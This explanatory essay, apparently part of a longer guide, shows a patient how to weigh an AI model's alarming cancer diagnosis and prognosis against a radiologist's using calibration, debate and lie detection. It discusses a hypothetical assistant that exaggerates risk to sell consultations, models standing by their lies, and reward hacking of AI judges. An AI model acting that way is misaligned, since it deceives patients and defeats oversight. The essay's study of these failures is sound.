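Often a person has no test available, or has to decide before the result arrives. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* says a layperson faced with conflicting experts can either assess the issue herself or assess the experts. It calls the first option extremely unpromising, since training gives experts a significant advantage. Goldman takes the second approach and lists five kinds of evidence the layperson could use.

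The woman cannot judge every technical claim, but she can compare the two sides' arguments by checking whether each answers the other's points. If the radiologist explains why the blood results do not suggest cancer, and the assistant only repeats its conclusion, the radiologist probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are an unreliable sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters can sound well informed. This applies strongly to chatbots. In the Colombian study, the models whose written answers addressed the question most directly tended to be less correct (a correlation of −0.46, though across only 15 models).

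Agreement among several experts is useful only to the extent that they would not all make the same mistake. Agreement between two radiologists who read the images separately may be stronger evidence than agreement among five chatbots that read the same report.

**Credentials and ratings.** A specialist qualification shows that established experts tested the holder's knowledge. Goldman regards credentials as a form of agreement by other experts, so they too are weaker evidence if a whole field shares a bias. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is an independent evaluation on the kind of task the user needs help with. If the user is asking about a liver scan, a high score on general medical questions would be a poor substitute for a high score on reading liver scans.

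**Interests.** If only one side has a reason to mislead, the other deserves more trust. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by non-profits and 5% of those funded by drug companies. An interest can distort a sincere opinion as well as lead someone to lie. The company behind the woman's assistant earns money from urgent consultations, and she should also ask whether the radiologist gains from ordering or avoiding further tests.

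Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. He argues that people can assess it even if they couldn't judge the expert's claims when they were made, because some claims become easy to check later. Only an expert can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, a biopsy eventually shows whether a scan was read correctly. The woman can ask the hospital how often biopsies have confirmed its radiologists' readings, and look for a similar record for the assistant. If she finds none for the assistant, she has no good reason to prefer its confidence to the radiologist's doubt.

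These five kinds of evidence can conflict, and Goldman offers no formula for combining them. In her case most of them favour the radiologist, who has relevant training, saw the images and has no stake in alarming her. A good track record for the assistant on similar scans would be the strongest reason to reconsider.

She should decide beforehand whom she will ask, and take every answer into account. If she keeps asking until somebody gives the answer she hopes for, a stray result becomes more likely with every attempt, as with the company's ten blood tests. If two careful opinions still conflict, a biopsy will usually be more informative than a third reading of the same papers, because it provides evidence that neither of the first two sources had.

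## Checking a forecast such as a prognosis

A biopsy can show whether the spots on the woman's liver are cancer, but no test can confirm that she has a 60% chance of dying within two years. A test examines something that exists now, while the 60% is the share of patients like her who will die in that time. Asking several chatbots wouldn't help much, because they tend to make the same forecasting errors. But she can check the forecaster by finding out how often people died after it gave them similar forecasts.

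The 60% also applies only if she has cancer. Suppose that 2% of women her age with harmless cysts die within two years. If she has a 70% chance of having cancer, her overall chance of dying within two years is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 2%, or about 43%. A negative biopsy would lower her chance of having cancer to 19% and her overall chance of dying to about 13%.

### What one outcome can show

Suppose the biopsy confirms cancer, and a cancer specialist puts the patient's chance of dying within two years at 30%, while the assistant puts it at 60%. Her death would be twice as probable on the assistant's forecast as on the specialist's (0.60 / 0.30), so it would favour the assistant's forecast by only two to one. Her survival would favour the specialist's by 1.75 to one (0.70 / 0.40). Someone who initially found the two forecasts equally credible would give the assistant's a 67% chance of being the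 better one if she died, and 36% if she survived.

This uncertainty makes a dishonest forecast hard to detect. If the assistant correctly estimated her risk of dying at 30% but told her 60% to sell a consultation, the forecast would still seem to come true for about 30 out of 100 such patients. For the other 70, the company could point out that the assistant had given a 40% chance of survival. Only comparing a large set of forecasts with their outcomes can expose the exaggeration.

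### Counting deaths among many patients

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 60% of the people it gives a 60% chance of dying do die, and likewise for its other percentages. The match will rarely be exact. Among 100 patients with a true risk of 60%, the number of deaths has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. About 95% of results lie within two standard deviations of the average, so about 50 to 70 deaths would be consistent with good calibration. Among 25 patients, the range is about 10 to 20 deaths, or 40% to 80%.

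A check on 25 patients is therefore easy to pass. If their true risk were only 30%, the number of deaths would still fall between 10 and 20 almost one time in five. With 100 patients, a forecast this far off would almost never pass. Smaller errors are harder to detect. If the true risk were 50%, a forecast of 60% would pass the 100-patient check about half the time. With 1,000 patients, the acceptable range narrows to about 57% to 63%, or 570 to 630 deaths.

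### The Brier score

The Brier score combines forecasts of different percentages into one number. For each patient, the scorer subtracts the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) from the forecast probability of death and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose each patient's true risk of death is 60%. A forecaster who says 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 when a patient dies and 0.6² = 0.36 when a patient lives, for an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 for each death and 0.81 for each survivor, for an expected score of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Lower scores are better, so the exaggerated forecast does better when a patient dies but worse on average.

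In general, if the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part comes from chance, and no forecast can remove it without more information about the patient. The second part is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster that wants a low score therefore does best by stating its real estimate. But this gives the woman's assistant a reason to be honest only if somebody keeps its score and the company cares about the result.

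### Calibration and ranking

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not be able to tell which patients are in more danger. In the table, three forecasters assess the same 100 patients, of whom 60 die. The ranking score is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who lived, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Researchers call this score the AUC, or the c-index when it also takes into account how long patients live.

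| Forecaster | Forecast for the 50 sicker patients (45 die) | Forecast for the other 50 (15 die) | Ranking score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the average | 60% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Separates the groups correctly | 90% | 30% | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Separates the groups but exaggerates | 95% | 60% | 0.81 | 0.20 |

The first forecaster is well calibrated but gives every patient only the group average. The third ranks patients as well as the second, because exaggerating the risks does not change their order. An instruction to alarm every user could also leave an assistant's ranking score unchanged while making all its percentages too high. A good ranking score may be enough for a hospital deciding whom to examine first, but the woman needs a percentage she can believe.

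### How well AI systems forecast

*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to her question. The researchers took the records of patients with one of five types of cancer, including bowel cancer, and turned them into short written descriptions. One group of patients came from a public dataset and the other from Providence, a US network of 51 hospitals. The researchers then asked GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no special training for the task, for each patient's chance of being alive at every half-year up to ten years. They compared it with statistical models trained on patients from the same two groups.

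GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates of survival time were often nearly as accurate as those of the trained models. For lung cancer in the public dataset, its average error was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for the trained model. For bowel cancer at Providence, its average error was 7.71 years, compared with 6.54. These errors are partly a product of the method, so they don't necessarily mean that a two-year forecast is hopeless. Many patients were still alive, so the researchers had to estimate when they would die, and GPT-5.6 Sol could not forecast beyond ten years.

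The model did better over shorter periods. Its average survival curve was closest to the real one in the first three years for the public dataset and the first five for Providence, and it underestimated survival after that. A two-year forecast falls within both periods, but an accurate average does not make the forecast right for one patient. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found that calibration was often poor for both the trained models and GPT-5.6 Sol. They recommend treating a language model's forecasts as rough estimates rather than personal risk predictions.

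*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-5.5 and two intensive care specialists, using records of 216 patients with bleeding around the brain. The model and the specialists estimated how likely each patient was to develop a dangerous complication in which part of the brain later loses its blood supply. The model ranked the patients by risk about as well as the specialists did. However, the specialists chose from four broad bands of probability, while the model gave exact percentages. When the researchers put the model's answers into the same bands, its forecasts from the first day's data no longer met their standard for being as good as the specialists'.

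The model's Brier score was between 0.183 and 0.189, depending on how many days of data it had. About 30% of the patients with a clear outcome developed the complication, so the model did only modestly better than a forecaster who said 30% every time, who would have scored 0.21. Its percentages were slightly too high by the fifth day. Its stated confidence was little help, since about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong.

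The model missed fewer of the patients who developed the complication, rating 3% to 12% of them as low risk, compared with 12% to 23% for the specialists. But it also rated fewer of the other patients as low risk, so the difference comes more from its tendency to give higher risk ratings than from a better ability to tell the two groups apart.

This caution was extreme in an older model, GPT-4o. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on first-day notes from a sample of 1,354 intensive care patients with acute kidney failure, about half of whom had died in hospital. The model predicted death for 93% of the patients who died and 87% of those who survived. A prediction of death therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 0.93 / 0.87, or 1.07. In the full group of patients, of whom 19% died, it would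 raise the estimated chance of death to about 20%.

The wording of the question probably contributed. The researchers told the model to answer "yes" if the notes suggested the patient was at risk of dying in hospital, which is true of many people in intensive care. A percentage would have been easier to check. Neither this study nor the one on cancer survival compared the model with doctors.

Conventional statistical models still have an advantage over language models where enough past records exist to train them. In *Comparing the performance of radiomics, nomograms, machine learning, and large language models*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how well five chatbots predicted deaths from severe pneumonia, and the best chatbot ranked patients by risk less accurately than a trained model. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested 15 older language models on seven medical forecasting tasks, and only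 one beat the conventional models, on one measure of one task.

The two kinds of model can also work together. In *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details such as difficulty walking from doctors' notes, and a statistical model to make the forecast. For colon cancer, the combination had a ranking score of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for cancer stage alone. Much of the gain came from age and sex, which together with stage reached 0.66.

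Their data also give a rough check on the woman's 60%. Half of the colon cancer patients whose disease had spread to other organs died within about 25 months of starting treatment at the hospital, so a 60% chance of dying within two years is plausible but somewhat pessimistic for that group. These patients varied widely, though, and the combined model moved 68% of them into lower risk categories than their stage suggested.

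| Study | Patients | Ranking score | Compared with | Checked on a separate patient group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zambrano Chaves and colleagues | About 23,000 with five cancers | 0.75 for prostate cancer in the public dataset | Trained model, 0.82 | Yes, two groups |
| Ay and colleagues | 216, of whom 201 had a clear outcome | 0.70 to 0.75 | Two specialists, 0.71 to 0.76 | No |
| Lin and colleagues | 599, of whom 120 were in the test set | 0.78 for the best chatbot | Trained model, 0.90 | No |
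| Kiermeyer and colleagues | 814 with colon cancer | 0.70 | Stage, age and sex, 0.66 | No |

Even a good record may not apply to the woman's assistant. Ay and colleagues switched off ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, and gave it the same neutral request for every patient. If a company built its assistant on the same model but told it to alarm users, its customers would get different forecasts from the ones that were scored.

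### How well doctors forecast

Doctors' forecasts need checking too. In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) asked 343 doctors who had referred 468 patients to hospices in Chicago how long those patients would live. A forecast counted as accurate if the patient's actual survival was within a third of the predicted time. Only 20% of the forecasts were accurate, while 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic.

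On average, the doctors predicted that patients would live 5.3 times as long as they did. Patients who died within days raise this average, because a forecast of two months for someone who lives for four days is wrong by a factor of 15. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* lists the study's median forecast as 77 days and the median survival as 24, a ratio of about three. The doctors gave these estimates privately to the researchers, so the optimistic forecasts were not meant to comfort patients and were what would be called honest errors in an AI system.

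Doctors' forecasts were more likely to be wrong the longer they had known the patient, while the most experienced doctors were more accurate. Christakis and Lamont suggest asking for a second opinion from an experienced doctor who is less personally invested in the patient. The woman could follow this advice, although the patients in their study were much closer to death than she may be.

A more recent study, *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, covered 1,833 patients with incurable cancer. Doctors and nurses jointly predicted whether each patient would live for days, weeks or months, and were right 61.9% of the time. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right 77% of the time, but they predicted only 37% of the deaths that happened that soon, so such a prediction was stronger evidence than the lack of one.

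Doctors did better when they gave a range. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005), cancer specialists considered each of 102 patients with incurable cancer and estimated the survival times that 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would outlive. These estimates were well calibrated. For example, 10% of the patients died before the time that the specialists had expected 90% to outlive. This result does not conflict with the hospice study, because the doctors there gave a single length of time for patients who were already dying.

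None of these studies compared doctors' survival forecasts with a current language model's for the same cancer patients, so the woman cannot assume that either her doctor or the assistant forecasts better. As with the diagnosis, she should get the doctor's estimate before mentioning the assistant's.

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, found that a computer's forecast can change a specialist's. They had 51 cancer specialists estimate the prognoses of three invented patients, before and after seeing a forecast from an imaginary algorithm. Seeing the forecast raised the share of estimates close to those of an established prognostic index from 54.9% to about 76%. Because the researchers had based the algorithm's forecasts on that index, the increase mainly measures how far the doctors followed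 the algorithm, and a wrong forecast might have influenced them too.

### When a good record misleads

A forecaster can be calibrated for a whole group and wrong for part of it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 patients a 60% chance of dying, and 60 die, but the risk is 75% for the 50 oldest and 45% for the 50 youngest. The forecast matches the total number of deaths but is 15 percentage points too high for every younger patient, and the woman, at 62, might be one of them.

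How researchers choose patients can cause a similar mismatch. Ay and colleagues left out patients who died before the fifth day, so their results may not apply to the most seriously ill. The Providence patients had all started drug treatment for a confirmed cancer, but the woman has not.

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts by changing how patients are treated. Suppose 100 patients each have a 60% risk of death with ordinary treatment, and the forecast persuades their doctors to use a better treatment that lowers the risk to 40%. If 40 patients die, the forecast looks exaggerated, although it was right when the doctors received it and probably saved 20 lives.

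The opposite case is more dangerous, because a gloomy forecast can lead to less treatment and so fulfil itself. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to every patient with advanced cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital starts using a model to predict survival and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse forecast, so they get no radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

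The model's record can hide the harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. With radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Once the hospital follows the model, 60 of the slow-growing group still survive, but only 20 of the fast-growing group do. Although 20 more patients die within six months, the model's ranking score rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

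A calibration check would show a change here, since the model predicted 40 survivors among patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 lived. But calibration also gets worse when a forecast leads to better treatment and saves lives. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed patients' outcomes, so it was useless for choosing treatment. To find out whether a forecast helps, researchers have to compare what happens to patients with and without it.

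### What to ask for

As with any published figure, the woman can first ask which patients the 60% describes. For a forecast, the treatment they received matters most. She should be especially careful not to refuse treatment because of a forecast that assumes she will go untreated.

She can ask the assistant to find a forecasting tool that researchers have tested on similar patients. *Development of tools for all-cause mortality prediction in heart failure patients* (2026) suggests that language models may be more useful for this than for making the forecast themselves. Her doctor should confirm that the tool suits her and enter her details, because an assistant with a reason to alarm her could choose an unsuitable tool.

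Next, she should ask for two ranges. One is the uncertainty in the percentage, such as 50% to 65%. The other is how long the worst-off tenth, the middle patient and the best-off tenth live. Stockler and colleagues asked doctors for these estimates. If the risk of dying stayed constant, a 60% chance of death within two years would mean a tenth of patients die within three months, half die within 18 months, and a tenth live for more than five years. Real risks change over time, but the calculation shows how widely survival times can vary for the same percentage.

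Finally, she can ask for predictions she can check sooner. Her own survival for a few months would be a poor test because both forecasts make it likely. If her monthly risk is constant, she has an 80% chance of being alive after six months under the assistant's forecast and a 91% chance under the specialist's 30% forecast.

A prediction about her next scan could be much more informative. Suppose she has not yet had the biopsy, and the assistant predicts that the spots will have grown visibly in eight weeks. If 80% of such cancers and 5% of cysts grow that much, growth would be 16 times as likely with cancer and would raise her belief that she has cancer from 70% to 97%. She should not delay a biopsy or treatment to run this test, but she can use a scan that her doctor has already planned. She should write down the prediction, its probability and the date beforehand, so that nobody can reinterpret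 it later. A correct prediction would support the diagnosis, but it would be weak evidence that 60% of patients like her die within two years, rather than 40% or 80%.

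## Having two AI systems argue the question

When two sources disagree, a person can compare how well each answers the other's points. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method based on this comparison. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues intended the method mainly for training, because a developer could reward the winner even on questions that no human could answer unaided. But a person can also use a debate to check a single claim.

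The method has five steps:

1. Both systems see the question.
2. Each gives its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides which system offered more true and useful information.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In most later experiments, the researchers decide which answer each system must defend, so one of the two argues for a false answer.

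### Why the truth may have an advantage

The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting, but they give examples where it holds. One is counting prime numbers, which only 1 and the number itself divide exactly. Suppose the judge can add and test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to count all the primes below 1,000. There are 168, and one system claims there are 170.

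Suppose an AI system claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. A second system, its opponent, asks how many are below 500 and how many are above. The two figures must add up to 170, so at least one is false. If the first system answers 95 and 75, the first figure is right but the second should be 73, so the opponent picks the upper half and asks for another split. After about ten splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Doubling the range adds only one split, so the judge could settle a dispute about a range far too large to count.

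The advantage over a single adviser can be written as a formula. Let *H* be the judge's verdict on a question *q*. An adviser who speaks alone wins if

there is a statement *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) = yes

With an opponent, the statement must survive every possible reply *y*:

there is a statement *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = yes

A misleading statement can fool a judge who hears it alone, but in a debate it fails if any reply exposes it. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect debaters and enough statements, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy, since no real system argues perfectly.

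They also ran a small experiment in which the judge, a simple program, had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing systems chose which pixels to reveal. The systems could not fake the pixels.

### An argument about the scan report

Suppose the woman gives her scan report and blood results to two assistants from other companies. She asks one to argue that the spots are bowel cancer that has spread, and the other to argue that they are harmless cysts. She passes each one's statements to the other, limits every statement to 100 words, and asks them to support any claim about her documents with an exact quotation.

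The assistant arguing that the lesions are cancer quotes the sentence "The lesions are suspicious." Its opponent quotes the next one, "Cysts are not excluded and biopsy is advised." The person judging the debate finds both sentences in her copy of the text. Without an opponent, the first assistant would have had no reason to show her the second sentence.

The first assistant then claims that the spots have grown since an earlier scan. The second points to a line in the report, "No previous imaging for comparison." She finds the line herself and needs no medical knowledge to reject the claim.

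She should not conclude from this that the spots are cysts. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the original debate proposal has judges automatically vote against a debater they catch in a lie. That rule makes sense in training, where it discourages lying. But the woman told this assistant to argue for cancer, so the fact that it made something up shows only that one argument for cancer is bad.

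Next they argue about her blood results. One says a raised value points to bowel cancer, and the other says harmless conditions can raise it too. Both may be right, so she needs to know how often each happens in patients like her. Her papers do not contain that information, and she would have to get it from a published source or a doctor.

Finally, one assistant predicts that a biopsy would find cancer cells and the other predicts that it would not. Neither has a biopsy result to quote, so further rounds would add only rhetoric. Irving and colleagues make the general point that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed. A debate about her 60% chance of dying would stall for the same reason.

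### Judges who could not read the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates in which only the debaters could see the evidence. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and defended opposite answers to a question about it for three rounds. The judge saw the arguments but not the story. A program marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

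| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations. When they chose wrongly after consulting a single adviser, it was usually because the adviser was defending the wrong answer and the judge had failed to get the key passages out of it. Letting human judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

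*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller advantage for debate across nine sets of questions, using only AI judges. Debate beat a single adviser throughout. When the debaters had read an article that the judges could not see, debate also helped most of the judges, but they did better still when they read the article themselves. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the debaters had no hidden text, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than when answering alone.

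Kenton and colleagues concede that an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. They remain optimistic partly because developers train models to answer questions rather than to judge debates, so further training might make the models better judges. The woman's case falls between the two kinds of test because she has the scan report but does not understand all of it.

### Newer tests with human judges

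Both of those studies used models that are now old. Two later experiments had people judge factual claims.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Of these topics, it is the closest to the woman's question. Half the people held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The debaters and the single adviser were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources.

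In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human judges. The topics were little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from. About half the judges started with a false belief about their topic.

| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after |
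|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, while a single adviser did not. But the judges' 57.6% accuracy is not far above guessing, and with about 90 judges, it has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements without having experts check them.

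In the COVID-19 experiment, debate clearly outperformed a single adviser only for judges with mainstream views, who were correct 71.1% of the time after a debate and 55.9% after hearing one adviser. Sceptical judges were correct 69.0% and 64.3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, and the second score is worse than they would have got by always answering 50%.

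The single adviser again argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The detailed results imply that judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser defended the right answer, and in 37% when it defended the wrong one. If people trusted every adviser equally, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have served them better than a debate. Debate is therefore the better choice mainly when someone has reason to doubt the adviser, as the woman does.

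A debate is still much weaker evidence than a biopsy. If a judge picks the right side 70% of the time, whichever side that is, the verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.3. The woman's positive biopsy has a ratio of 45. A verdict of "cancer" from such a judge would raise her belief that she has cancer from 70% to 84%, and by less if the debaters repeated the first assistant's mistakes.

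She might do better with help from relatives. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's separate verdicts and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among judges did not measurably improve accuracy, so her relatives should write down their verdicts before they talk.

Leaving the verdict to another AI system is riskier. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

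### How a debate can fail, and what its supporters reply

**The judge cannot verify the quotations.** Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct. Their AI judges were less accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote, and some believed unverified quotations despite the instructions. The researchers propose basing debates on evidence that the judge can check. They tested this with short stories, and say they don't know whether it would work for scientific disputes that draw on many publications. The woman can search her scan report for a quotation in seconds, but she would have to look up every medical study that the assistants cite.

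**Both debaters can share a mistake.** If both assistants wrongly treat a certain blood result as ruling out cysts, the one defending cysts may never challenge that claim. Using models from different companies gives limited protection, because their errors are correlated. Both assigned answers may also be wrong. If the spots are an infection, neither assistant is assigned to argue for it, so the open question about possible causes should come before the debate.

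Some supporters of debate reply by letting the opponent agree. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could accept or reject it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and all the judges were AI models.

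A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. So before setting up a full debate, the woman could ask a second assistant for its best objection to the diagnosis, with quotations.

**The false argument is too long to refute.** A debater can make an argument with so many steps that neither side can find the one that is false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. If the woman had time to check five of 100 steps at random, she would have a 5% chance of finding the false one. The prime-number example avoids this problem only because the opponent can always tell which half is wrong.

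*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debate in which the second system estimates how probable each step of an argument is, without having to identify which one is false. The paper proves that such a debate can work under certain assumptions, but it does not test whether a person could follow one.

One objection to debate is that the better speaker wins, whether or not they are right. In conversations with a single AI system, people who were unsure of an answer found true and false arguments equally persuasive, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Supporters reply that in a debate, skill helps the honest side more. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive, though the 2024 study by Kenton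 and colleagues found only a small gain from stronger debaters.

Both studies used models that developers had trained to be honest, and the models in Khan's experiments often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A model that lied willingly might be harder to beat in a debate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the effects of training models to win arguments. A Google model learned to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Debate also gave better results when the researchers instructed the model to misbehave.

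In early trials, the critic won almost every time because it wrote ever longer critiques and the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real mistake. The experiment had no human judges, and nobody knows whether the same limit would protect a patient from a persuasive but false medical argument.

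## Looking for signs that the system is lying

A debate and a biopsy both test the claim itself. A person can also examine the system that made the claim for signs that it internally represents the claim as false. These signs are evidence about the assistant's sincerity, not about what is in the woman's liver. She can look for some of them at home, but others are visible only to whoever trains or runs the model.

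### What a user can try

Asking "Are you sure?" is easy but reveals very little, because a lying system may stand by its answer, as an honest one usually would. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, got GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, to lie and then asked it follow-up questions. It stood by its lies more than 80% of the time, although nobody had told it to.

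The woman will learn more if she starts a new conversation, shares the same papers, and asks an open question, as she would when getting a second opinion. She should reword the question each time she asks.

She can also try to remove the company's motive by mentioning that she already has an appointment with a specialist elsewhere, which leaves the company nothing to sell her. If the answer then changes from "cancer" to "probably cysts", she has reason to be suspicious, because an appointment doesn't change what is in her liver. If the answer stays the same, she learns less, since the company may have instructed the assistant to alarm every user.

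If the company names the model behind its assistant, she can give the same papers to that model through its developer's app, which should not contain the company's instructions. This is the closest she can get to the comparison Ren and colleagues make in MASK. The two products may use different versions or settings, so different answers would be a warning sign but wouldn't prove that the assistant is lying.

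One changed answer is weak evidence of lying, because a model's answers vary by chance. If the assistant says "cancer" in 80% of attempts, whatever the wording, two attempts will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their answers to please a user. They first counted every change towards the user's opinion as a lie, but found that many were probably random. The woman should therefore ask each version of the question about five times. If the assistant said "cancer" all five times when she left out the appointment and never when she mentioned it, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

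She can also test whether the assistant's figures are consistent. If 60% of patients die within two years, median survival must be less than two years, and no more than 40% can live for five years. She can ask for each of these figures in a separate conversation, so that the assistant cannot adjust one to match another. If it says in one conversation that 60% die within two years and in another that half live for three, at least one of those figures is false. The contradiction would not show which one, or whether the assistant lied or guessed. Consistent figures are only mildly reassuring, because they may all follow from the same mistake.

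Finally, she can ask about the answer as if somebody else had received it. Hopkins and colleagues compared asking a model "Did you lie?" with asking it to read a transcript and judge whether the assistant in it had lied. Asking about a transcript worked better for models of every size. They suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when asked directly. To use this method, the woman would paste her question and the assistant's answer into a new conversation and ask whether the assistant in the transcript said anything false. The company's instruction would still apply if she used the same product.

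### Answers whose meaning changes

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, automated the practice of asking again. Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. A language program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
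3. A formula measures how widely the answers spread across the groups.

If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

Suppose the woman asks the assistant ten times what share of patients like her die within two years. If all ten answers mean "about 60%", the entropy is 0. If four are 60%, three are 40%, two are 75% and one is 25%, the entropy is 1.85. If no two agree, it is 3.32, the maximum for ten answers. A high value suggests that the assistant is making up a new figure each time.

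Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations, meaning wrong answers that depend on irrelevant random factors. In their medical example, a model is repeatedly asked the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib. Its answer is sometimes correct and sometimes a similar but wrong target.

The AUROC, the ranking score used above for forecasts, measures how well the method detects wrong answers. Here it is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy reached 0.790, while a version that measured only variation in wording reached 0.691. The models are now old, and the method sometimes grouped answers incorrectly. In one case, it separated answers that gave an exact date from answers that gave only the year.

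For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues checked one fact at a time. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who were not very well known, and the researchers extracted 150 claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

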